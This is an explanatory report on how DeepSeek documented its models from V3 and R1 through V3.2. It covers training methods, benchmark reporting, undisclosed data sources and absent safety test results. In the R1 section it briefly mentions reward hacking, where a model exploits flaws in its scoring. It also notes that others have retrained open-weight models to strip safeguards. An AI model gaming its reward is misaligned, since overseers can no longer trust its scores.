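# Documentation and missing safety information in DeepSeek's releases after R1

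## What DeepSeek published up to R1

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and lets anyone download its main models. It released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. It published a long paper with each on how it had built the model. By the end of September 2025 it had released five updates (V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp), which it described much more briefly. It published a fuller report with V3.2 in December 2025.

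People outside DeepSeek depend largely on these documents to learn how it trained the models, on what text, with how much computing, and whether it checked them for harmful behaviour. If DeepSeek published no result for a test, readers can't tell from that alone whether it skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

After R1, DeepSeek published less about how it trained its models, but two other gaps date back to the V3 and R1 papers. Those papers name no sources for the training data and give no results from safety tests of the models' own answers.

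### What can come with a model

The core of a release is the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, says a model has open weights if its developer offers them for free download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter test, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

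Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the checks before release have to be right. Users can also retrain the models they download, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that people have done this to numerous open-weight models to make them perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

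Code may come with the weights. Inference code runs the finished model, while training code would let someone else repeat the training, given the data and the hardware. Then there are the documents. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme that grades AI releases by completeness, defines several of them:

- A release note announces a version and tells existing users what changed.
- A model card is a short descriptive page published with the model, in DeepSeek's case on the download site Hugging Face. The framework recommends that it cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) explains the benefit: someone building on the model can find out what its developer meant it for and where it is weak.
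- A data card describes the training data, including how the developer collected it.
- A technical report explains how the developer built the model and how well it performs. The framework does not expect enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the model.
- A system card sets out the developer's safety tests, the risks and the safeguards.

A developer can publish a lot about how to build a model and little about its dangers. The framework's 17 components do not include release notes or system cards, and it recommends but does not require that the model card describe risks. A developer could therefore reach the top class, which includes datasets and training code, without publishing a single safety test.

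### How training works

In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and training adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions with good answers. The rest is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

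V3 and R1 are both mixture-of-experts models. Much of each network consists of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. This allows the model to be very large without a proportional increase in computation per token.

### The V3 report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) consists mostly of very specific engineering detail. It describes a model with 61 layers and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. From the fourth layer on, each layer has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a routing step selects eight for each token.

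DeepSeek also explains the less standard parts, with equations. Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, which wastes hardware. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number, called a bias, to each expert's score when choosing which experts to run. After each training step, the bias goes down if the expert was overloaded and up if it was underloaded, by 0.001 for most of pre-training. The bias doesn't affect how much each chosen expert's output counts. To test the method, DeepSeek trained models of 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters with and without it. It ran similar comparisons for multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. Both sets of results include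 benchmarks on which the new method did slightly worse.

DeepSeek states that it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it gives the settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, climbs to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has processed 10 trillion tokens, and then falls in stages. Two further phases of 1,000 steps each lengthen the input that V3 can handle from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000. DeepSeek reports using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), which it breaks down by stage. It also describes the eight-bit number format that made training cheaper and offers advice to chip makers. In trials on two smaller models, it reports, the training error with this format stayed within 0.25% of the error in runs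 with a more precise format.

The V3 report covers post-training more briefly but still gives many details. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, coding and logic, it generated answers with an internal R1 model. These were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to combine R1's accuracy with a plainer style, then selected their best outputs. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older model, V2.5, drafted the answers and human annotators checked them.

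In the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used fixed rules to score answers that a program could check and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to score the rest. For open-ended questions, it also used V3's own judgments as feedback. It took this approach from constitutional AI, in which a model assesses answers against written principles, but it did not publish the principles.

### The R1 preprint

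*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper posted before peer review, deals mainly with post-training. It had less architecture to explain because R1 shares V3's. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the two models have the same architecture and differ in their training recipe.

The preprint starts with R1-Zero, an experiment in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, without the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes first. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, which a program can verify in mathematics and coding, and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model at this point because long training can lead to reward hacking, where a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

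The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparison. For each question the model generates a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose four of sixteen answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, so DeepSeek does not need the separate "critic" model that other methods use to estimate one. A critic is typically as large as the model being trained. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises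 drift from a reference model.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. The responses grew longer, and the model began to go back over its earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of that. The responses were also hard to read and mixed languages, so R1-Zero served more as evidence that reinforcement learning alone could produce this kind of reasoning than as a finished product.

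For R1 itself DeepSeek describes four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on thousands of long worked solutions. It tried several ways of collecting them, including human clean-up of R1-Zero's outputs.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language. That reward lowered performance slightly, and DeepSeek kept it for readability.
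3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and so collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions and the like, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on all kinds of prompts, with rules for mathematics, coding and logic and with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

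In the third stage, DeepSeek returned to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it, using the second-stage model only for its answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a version updated after R1 came out, wrongly describes the fine-tuning as continuing from the second-stage model. Readers can catch this error only because DeepSeek documented the step.

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had not worked. The first was process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was right, and the scoring model was vulnerable to reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and uses a second model to estimate which are promising. Text offers vastly more continuations than a board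 game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough estimator. It added that these failures do not prove either approach hopeless. Raschka describes how DeepSeek later returned to having a model grade reasoning in DeepSeekMath V2.

DeepSeek also compared two ways of training smaller models, using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. One trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while one fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. Results like these can save other laboratories a good deal of money.

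Even so, nobody could rerun the training from these two documents. DeepSeek doesn't give the group size or the constants in the GRPO objective, and the R1 preprint has no GPU-hour figure.

### What was already missing

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has about ten pages on computing infrastructure and about one on how DeepSeek built the pre-training data. On that page DeepSeek states that it raised the proportion of mathematics and code compared with V2 and covered more languages. Elsewhere it states that most of the data is in English and Chinese. It gives no figures for these proportions and names no source for any of the 14.8 trillion tokens. *The Model Openness Framework* requires a data card even for its lowest class of openness.

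R1 has the same problem because it uses V3's base model and takes some of its 200,000 non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning set. V3's reasoning examples came from an internal R1 model, and the V3 report does not describe how that model was trained. The two papers refer to each other, but neither lists the sources of the data. For the reasoning examples that were new in R1, DeepSeek gives the number and explains how it selected them, but does not say where the questions came from.

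The only safety figures in the V3 report are from the "Safety" column of RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. V3 scored 87.0, or 89.5 when DeepSeek combined several of its votes. These scores could mislead readers, because a model may be good at picking the safer of two answers and still produce a dangerous one when a user asks for it. The report has no figure for how often V3 does this. The limitations DeepSeek lists for V3 are that it needs a lot of hardware to run and could be faster. The appendices cover the contributors, low-precision training and the specialisation of experts.

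*DeepSeek-R1* shows that safety training took place. In the fourth stage of training, DeepSeek scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the reasoning, but helpfulness only on the final summary. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after "safety RL", and writes that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

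DeepSeek reported how much accuracy R1 lost through safety training, but not how much safer the training made it. The main comparison covers 20 benchmarks in English, coding, mathematics and Chinese, and none measures how often R1 complies with harmful requests or how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal. The preprint's list of future work does not mention safety either. DeepSeek may have run such tests before January 2025 without publishing the results. It later published safety results for R1 in a supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper.

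## Model cards, release notes and a short paper: V3-0324 to V3.2-Exp

Four of DeepSeek's five updates between March and September 2025 came with a model card and a release note but no paper. The fifth, V3.2-Exp, came with a six-page paper. The shift to model cards began in March with V3-0324, two months after the R1 preprint, and continued in May with R1-0528, before V3.1 came out in August.

### V3-0324

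DeepSeek's release note of 25 March 2025 lists three improvements: stronger reasoning, better web front-end code and better tool use. It also announces a switch to the MIT License, which permits almost any use. The model card is longer. A user's copy of the card, *DeepSeek-V3-0324* on Hugging Face, shows four benchmark scores beside those of the original V3. Scores rose from 39.6 to 59.4 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

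Most of the card is instructions for running the model. DeepSeek prints the system prompt from its own app and its templates for file uploads and web search. It also explains that its servers use a temperature of 0.3 when a developer requests 1.0 (temperature controls how random the output is). DeepSeek describes the model's structure only as "exactly the same" as V3's and includes nothing about training. The card's citation entry is for the V3 report.

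Since the structure was unchanged, the extra 20 points on AIME presumably came from training. According to the Chinese blog 苏米客, the reasoning gains came from reinforcement learning techniques borrowed from R1, and the base model is the same one V3 used. The passage appears to repeat DeepSeek's Chinese announcement. The explanation is plausible but second-hand, and it does not identify the techniques or the training examples.

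The card also omits the test conditions for its scores. It doesn't give a year for AIME, which a reader has to infer from DeepSeek's V3.1 card, published five months later, where the same 59.4 appears under "AIME 2024". On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, V3-0324 scores 49.2 on its own card and 43.0 on V3.1's. The March card doesn't date its LiveCodeBench problems, but the two tests can't have used the same set, because the later one covers problems up to May 2025.

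### R1-0528

DeepSeek's release note of 28 May 2025 has four bullet points: better benchmark results, better front-end code, fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and support for structured output and function calling. None of them is about training. DeepSeek published the weights before the model card. In *DeepSeek updates its R1 reasoning AI model, releases it on Hugging Face*, Wiggers (2025) found only weights and configuration files on the model's Hugging Face page and reported that DeepSeek had called the upgrade "minor" in a WeChat message.

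The card, once it appeared, briefly explained the improvement. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, quotes DeepSeek as crediting "increased computational resources" and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training". The explanation identifies which stage of training changed, but not how much computing DeepSeek added or what the mechanisms were.

ModelScope, a Chinese site for downloading models, states that R1-0528 has the same base model as R1 and differs only in post-training. Zhitongcaijing's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025), a Chinese-language financial news report on DeepSeek's announcement, identifies it as the V3 base model of December 2024.

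ModelScope also reports that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, while the average length of the reasoning grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question. The new model got more answers right by using almost twice as many tokens, which raises the cost of running it. DeepSeek did not publish an account of R1-0528's training like the one in the R1 preprint, and NVIDIA (2025), which offers the model on its service, refers users to that older paper.

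DeepSeek repeated one experiment from that preprint. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning generated by R1-0528 and released the resulting model.

### V3.1 and V3.1-Base

V3.1 can answer directly, like V3, or reason step by step first, like R1. The user chooses a mode through the chat template, the markers that software places around each message. In its release note of 21 August 2025, DeepSeek advertises faster reasoning, the two modes, and better performance on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. In the note's only line on training, DeepSeek reports 840 billion tokens of continued pre-training (further next-token training of an existing base model).

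The V3.1 card expands this into three sentences. DeepSeek started from the original V3 base model and repeated the two training phases that had raised V3's input limit, using additional long documents. The first phase was ten times as long as in V3, and the second was 3.3 times as long. The result was V3.1-Base, which DeepSeek also released. The card also has a short passage on a change of number format.

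DeepSeek describes post-training only by saying that "post-training optimization" improved tool use. It does not explain how it trained one model to work in two modes, the release's main new feature.

The card gives much more detail about results, covering 17 benchmarks and comparing V3.1 with both V3-0324 and R1-0528. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, V3.1 scored 66.0 in its direct mode, compared with 45.4 for V3-0324. The card also reports that V3.1 in its reasoning mode did slightly worse than R1-0528 on three of the four general-knowledge tests.

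Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, V3.1 scored 30.0 and R1-0528 scored 8.9. DeepSeek notes that it ran the search tests with an internal system and tested R1-0528 using a "pre-defined workflow". Part of the gap could come from this difference in set-up, and outsiders can't rerun the comparison without the internal system.

NVIDIA (2025) also hosts V3.1 and had little to cite on its page for the model. The references include the V3 report and, under "Model Training Details", an article on the blogging platform Medium.

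### V3.1-Terminus

In its release note of 22 September 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had made V3.1 less likely to mix Chinese with English or produce stray characters, and had improved the model's work as a coding and search agent. The Terminus model card repeats these points and adds nothing about training. It does disclose a defect in which one group of parameters does not follow the number format that DeepSeek introduced with V3.1.

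The card compares Terminus with V3.1 on 12 benchmarks, of which nine scores rose and three fell. The largest rises were on BrowseComp, from 30.0 to 38.5, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 15.9 to 21.7. The score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp fell from 49.2 to 45.0. DeepSeek also changed the search agent's template and tools for this release, so the new weights aren't the only cause of the changes in the search scores. The template and tool changes can't account for the rise on Humanity's Last Exam, which DeepSeek ran without tools, and DeepSeek doesn't explain that rise in the card.

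Companies that redistribute the model have to fill in their own forms with what DeepSeek provides. NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1-terminus* (2025) marks the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". But this is weak evidence of what DeepSeek withheld, because NVIDIA also marks the benchmark scores as undisclosed, although DeepSeek had published twelve of them.

### V3.2-Exp

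DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September, a week after Terminus, with a release note, a model card and a paper. TechNode (2025) reported that the paper was available on GitHub. The paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), is more detailed than the model cards but less detailed than the earlier technical reports. It documents one architectural change thoroughly, summarises post-training in less than a page, and covers little else.

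The change concerns attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. Ordinarily it compares each token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small component, the "lightning indexer", that picks out the earlier tokens worth attending to. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ it computes the score

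$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j} \cdot \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The vectors $q_{t,j}$ and the weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the current token, and the vector $k_s$ comes from the earlier one. $H$ is the number of scoring heads, which work in parallel, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The model then applies its main attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 131,072-token text, the longest that V3.2-Exp accepts, that is one token in 64. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes very little computation.

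DeepSeek trained this in two stages. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce the model's existing attention pattern. It then turned on token selection and trained all the parameters for 15,000 steps. In this second stage, the indexer still learned only from the attention pattern, while the main model learned from next-token prediction. DeepSeek gives the learning rates, batch sizes and loss functions, about as much detail as in the V3 report.

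DeepSeek kept V3.2-Exp's post-training the same as Terminus's to isolate the effect of sparse attention. DeepSeek gives the same reason in the model card for aligning the two models' training settings. Of 14 benchmark scores, seven rose, six fell and one stayed the same. DeepSeek attributes three of the drops to shorter reasoning. It says the gap closes with intermediate versions that reason at similar length, but it does not publish their scores.

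V3.2-Exp had the same post-training as Terminus, so DeepSeek's description of it also told readers how Terminus had been trained, a week after Terminus came out. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, competitive programming, logical reasoning, coding agents and search agents. This stage also covered writing and general questions. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek next trained that model in a single stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences, using GRPO, the algorithm from the R1 preprint. Fixed rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a reward model graded each answer against criteria written for that prompt.

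This outline is useful but has few quantities. DeepSeek describes the specialists' reinforcement learning as "large-scale" but doesn't say how much computing it used. It also doesn't state how many examples the specialists produced or publish the grading criteria. It is unclear which data DeepSeek reused. DeepSeek writes that it used the same post-training data as for Terminus, but also that it fine-tuned every specialist from the V3.2 base model. New specialists would write new examples, so "the same data" may refer only to the questions.

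The paper refers readers to DeepSeek's published code for an unambiguous specification of the architecture. On 17 November, seven weeks after the release, DeepSeek added a notice to the model card explaining that this demonstration code had arranged position information wrongly inside the indexer, which could make the model perform worse. DeepSeek corrected the code, but anyone who had already relied on it for a detail of the indexer could have copied the mistake.

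### Does the V3 report describe the newer models?

The cards for V3-0324, V3.1 and Terminus all give the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* as the paper to cite. That report dates from December 2024, before any of the three models was released, though a citation entry doesn't imply that the paper fully describes the model.

The V3 report's description of the architecture still applies. DeepSeek states on each of the three cards that the model's structure is the same as V3's, and some of the instructions make sense only to someone who has read the report. On the V3.1 card, for example, DeepSeek tells users to load certain "bias" parameters at higher precision, apparently the ones that V3 uses for load balancing.

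The report is out of date on other points:

- **Input length.** The figures in the report for the two lengthening phases do not apply to V3.1-Base, on which Terminus also rests.
- **Number format.** V3's eight-bit numbers have a narrow range, so groups of them share a scaling factor, and V3.1 stores that factor in a different format.
- **Post-training.** The report describes a model without a separate reasoning mode. V3.1 and Terminus have one, and DeepSeek contrasts the single stage of reinforcement learning used for Terminus with the several stages it had used for earlier models.

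V3 had also learned from examples written by specialist models, so the later method had a precedent. But nobody could work out from the V3 report how DeepSeek trained Terminus. The documentation for V3.1 is worse, because the V3.2-Exp paper attributes the newer post-training only to Terminus and V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek may have trained V3.1 the same way, but its documents do not establish that.

### The claim of "comprehensive technical reports"

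On an undated page called *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek tells users that it publishes "comprehensive technical reports for each model". If each release counts as a model, this is wrong for V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1 and Terminus, which had no report of their own. V3.2-Exp had one, but it is hardly comprehensive at six pages, including the references and an appendix.

A more charitable reading is that V3 and R1 are the models and the later releases are versions of them. This fits V3-0324 and R1-0528 fairly well, since they kept the old base model. It fits V3.1 less well. That release had a new base model and a new way of operating, but DeepSeek still referred readers to the V3 report.

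Because the page is undated, DeepSeek may have written the sentence when it was true. But DeepSeek also states on the page that it releases all its weights under the MIT License, and it did not announce that change for the V3 line until V3-0324. DeepSeek therefore probably wrote the page after its first release without a report.

### Possible reasons for the shorter documents

DeepSeek doesn't explain in the cards or notes why they are so short. The best-supported reason is that these were incremental updates to models it had already described. Four of the five kept V3's architecture, and V3-0324 and R1-0528 apparently kept its base model as well. Raschka likewise counts V3.1 and V3.2-Exp among DeepSeek's smaller releases. This explains well why DeepSeek wrote no new chapters on architecture, but not why it was silent on post-training, which is the part that changed. R1 had also kept V3's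 base model, yet DeepSeek wrote a long paper on R1's post-training.

Speed is a weaker explanation. The intervals between the five releases were 64, 85, 32 and 7 days, and the R1-0528 weights went online without a description. But DeepSeek had released weights that way before. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* in December 2024 that the V3 base model had no card or announcement yet, and DeepSeek's V3 collection on Hugging Face dates the full report to 27 December, the day after the company introduced V3. The only paper among the five releases came with V3.2-Exp, after the shortest interval, although DeepSeek may well have been preparing that model alongside Terminus.

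There is plenty of evidence that DeepSeek faced competition, but none that competition shortened its documents. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek releases AI model upgrade, intensifies rivalry with OpenAI* presents V3-0324 as a challenge to American companies, and Caixin's *DeepSeek Unveils New Model With Sparse Attention, Slashes API Costs* (2025) describes a price war in China. Such pressure might lead a company to keep its methods secret, but when DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half in September, it also published the design that made long texts cheaper to process.

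Staff effort could plausibly explain the lack of fuller papers, but nobody has documented that it does. Raschka thinks a year between major releases is reasonable because each takes so much work. However, he notes that he has no connection with DeepSeek, and he is discussing the work of producing models, not writing papers.

Another possible reason, judging by the documents' contents, is that DeepSeek wrote them mainly for people who run the models. The cards are detailed on prompts, templates, number formats and software. Sparse attention needed more explanation because other developers had to write new code to support it, and Raschka believes that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp partly to get that software ready for V3.2. Writing for these readers would explain why DeepSeek gave the attention mechanism several pages and the training of the specialists one paragraph.

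The table sets out the record for each release. None of the results tables for V3.1, Terminus or V3.2-Exp includes a safety test.

| Release (2025) | Documents and length | Main change | Information on training | Results given | Paper cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 (25 March) | Release note with three improvements; card made up mostly of usage instructions | Better reasoning, front-end code and tool use | None in the English note or card | 4 benchmarks, compared with V3 | V3 report |
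| R1-0528 (28 May) | Release note with four bullet points; card added after the weights | Longer reasoning, fewer hallucinations, function calling | More computing and unnamed "algorithmic optimization" in post-training | Benchmarks compared with R1, including AIME 2025 | R1 preprint, on NVIDIA's page |
| V3.1 and V3.1-Base (21 August) | One-page release note; card with three sentences on the base model's training | Direct and reasoning modes in one model | Longer versions of V3's two context phases; new number format; no post-training method | 17 benchmarks, compared with V3-0324 and R1-0528 | V3 report |
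| V3.1-Terminus (22 September) | Release note with two improvements; short card | Less mixing of languages, better agents | None at release; outline in the V3.2-Exp paper a week later | 12 benchmarks, compared with V3.1 | V3 report |
| V3.2-Exp (29 September) | Short release note; card; six-page paper | Sparse attention | Detailed for sparse attention; outline of post-training | 14 benchmarks, compared with Terminus | Its own paper |

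## The V3.2 report: what it specifies and what it leaves open

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 with a much fuller report than the six-page paper on V3.2-Exp. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives enough detail to rebuild the sparse attention almost completely, but it omits most of the reinforcement learning settings. It also describes DeepSeek's method for making agent tasks, though following that method would not produce the same tasks.

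### Sparse attention

V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, and the indexer formula and two training stages are also the same. In the first stage, a warm-up for the indexer alone, the learning rate was 10⁻³. For each token $t$, DeepSeek added up the main attention scores across all heads and rescaled them to sum to one. This gave a target distribution $p_t$ for the indexer's scores $I_t$, with the loss

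$$\mathcal{L}^{I} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{Softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In the second stage, DeepSeek computed this loss only over the 2,048 selected tokens and used a learning rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. The report also gives the step counts and batch sizes.

The report uses symbols for the number of scoring heads in the indexer and the size of their vectors, but doesn't give their values. These appear in the published software settings. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, the indexer has 64 heads with 128 dimensions each, and every layer has its own indexer. The main attention has 128 heads. The report's equations also don't show how to arrange position information inside the indexer, which was wrong in DeepSeek's demonstration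 code until 17 November. According to DeepSeek's correction on the *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* card, the indexer needs a "non-interleaved" layout, while the main attention needs an interleaved one.

DeepSeek doesn't name the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) or say whether the learning rates stayed constant. It also doesn't say outright whether V3.2 and V3.2-Exp share a base model, though the matching step counts suggest that they do.

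Other laboratories have used DeepSeek's sparse attention despite these gaps. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University added it to their own 744-billion-parameter model. They ran 1,000 warm-up steps and then trained on 20 billion tokens, about 2% of what DeepSeek used in its second stage. The adapted model matched or beat the original on three of four long-text tests, but its score on the fourth fell from 66.3 to 63.0. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same two stages on a multimodal model with a different attention design. Both teams used their own models and data, so their work shows that others can apply the method from DeepSeek's description, but it does not reproduce V3.2.

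### Reinforcement learning

DeepSeek kept GRPO and the single combined training stage from V3.2-Exp. It describes four changes to standard GRPO that keep long training runs stable:

- It corrected the formula that estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference model. The old estimate could give some unlikely tokens enormous weight.
- It skipped some of the worse answers. DeepSeek generates answers in large batches and updates the model several times on each batch, so some answers no longer resemble what the current model would write.
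- It kept the choice of experts fixed. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can send the same token to different experts, so DeepSeek records the experts used in generation and reuses them in training. It calls this Keep Routing.
- It recorded which improbable tokens the sampling step had ruled out and ruled them out in training as well.

DeepSeek gives equations for the first two. It skips an answer $o$ if the answer's advantage is negative and

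$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\theta}(o_t)} > \delta$$

Here $|o|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is each token's probability when the model generated the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the current model. DeepSeek doesn't give the value of the threshold $\delta$. If it is very low, the model learns from few of its mistakes, and if it is very high, the rule has no effect.

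| Setting | What it controls | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | Answers generated per question | No value |
| $\varepsilon$ | How much one update can change a token's probability | No value |
| $\beta$ | Strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model | No value; a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics |
| $\delta$ | When to skip a below-average answer | No value |
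| Top-p and top-k | Which improbable tokens the sampling step rules out | No values |
| Length penalty | How much long answers lose | No value; lower for the Speciale variant |
| Training steps | Length of the run | "Thousands" |

The formula for the advantage also differs from the one in the R1 preprint. It still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. If four of sixteen answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, compared with about +1.73 and −0.58 under the old formula. The new formula appears in a passage that reviews standard GRPO, and DeepSeek doesn't comment on the difference, so a reader can't be sure whether DeepSeek deliberately changed the method or just simplified the formula.

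The V3.2 report mostly lists the parts of the reward system. Besides the rule-based scores and the reward model also used in V3.2-Exp, the system has a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language, both for reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek didn't publish the grading criteria or the reward models, and it doesn't explain how it weighted the rewards.

The same is true of the examples from specialist models, which now cover six domains instead of five. Different models wrote the examples for the reasoning and direct modes. DeepSeek still doesn't say how many examples it used, although it gave totals for V3 and R1. It reports that a model trained on these examples performs only slightly worse than the specialists and that reinforcement learning removes the difference, but gives no scores.

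The report also gives little evidence for the stability changes. DeepSeek calls Keep Routing crucial and says skipping some answers helped in "certain training scenarios", but shows no training curves or comparisons. It published such comparisons for V3's load-balancing method.

DeepSeek's released code covers running the model but not training it. The V3.2-Exp model card links to an inference demonstration and to fast routines for the attention step. OSAI Index, a website that assesses the openness of AI models, likewise found only sparse code and inference examples in V3's repository. DeepSeek (2026) later published a documentation PDF for V3.2, which has a few lines on architecture but no reinforcement learning settings.

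### Agent tasks

DeepSeek made or collected four kinds of agent task (search, coding, code interpretation and general tool use) and gives a count for each. It describes the procedure for three of them in enough detail to imitate.

For coding, DeepSeek collected problem reports and their fixes from GitHub, then had an agent build a working copy of the software for each one. It accepted a copy only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. For search, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects, several others tried to answer them, and another checked the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer was right and all the attempted answers were wrong.

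The general tasks are the most unusual. An agent fills a database with information from the internet and writes tools for querying it. It then proposes a simple task and writes two short programs, one that solves the task using the tools and one that checks the solution. The agent makes the task harder in rounds, updating both programs each time. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. It prints one example in full, a three-day trip from Hangzhou with rules about budgets and restaurant ratings, along with the tools for it.

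The description of the code interpreter tasks is much less detailed. DeepSeek says it "curated" problems in mathematics, logic and data science, but doesn't say where it found them or how it chose them.

Even for the better-documented kinds, DeepSeek leaves out the instructions it gave the agents, the rules for filtering GitHub and the search settings. The report has no link to the finished environments. It is also unclear which model DeepSeek used to build them. DeepSeek writes that V3.2 powered the search and coding pipelines, which must mean a version from before training was complete. But when it later tests "the model used for synthesis" on the general tasks, the results list V3.2-Exp. Anyone can download V3.2-Exp or the final V3.2 and run a similar procedure, but they would get different tasks.

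DeepSeek published evidence that the general tasks were useful. On a random sample of 50, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time on its first attempt and GPT-5 62%, so the tasks were hard but not impossible. DeepSeek then trained an early version of V3.2 on these tasks alone, with the reasoning mode off, and the model's scores rose on three outside tool-use benchmarks. The reinforcement learning section lacks this kind of comparison. DeepSeek gives the results only in a graph, with no table of scores.

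DeepSeek also prints the prompts it used to get the model to call tools while reasoning, including a limit of 20 code executions. The resulting "cold-start" examples only had to work occasionally, since reinforcement learning would build on the successes. DeepSeek doesn't say how many examples it collected.

### Evaluation

The V3.2 report describes its test conditions more clearly than the earlier model cards do. It gives the dates of the LiveCodeBench problems (August 2024 to April 2025), the year of each mathematics contest, the temperature, the context limit and the prompt for mathematics questions.

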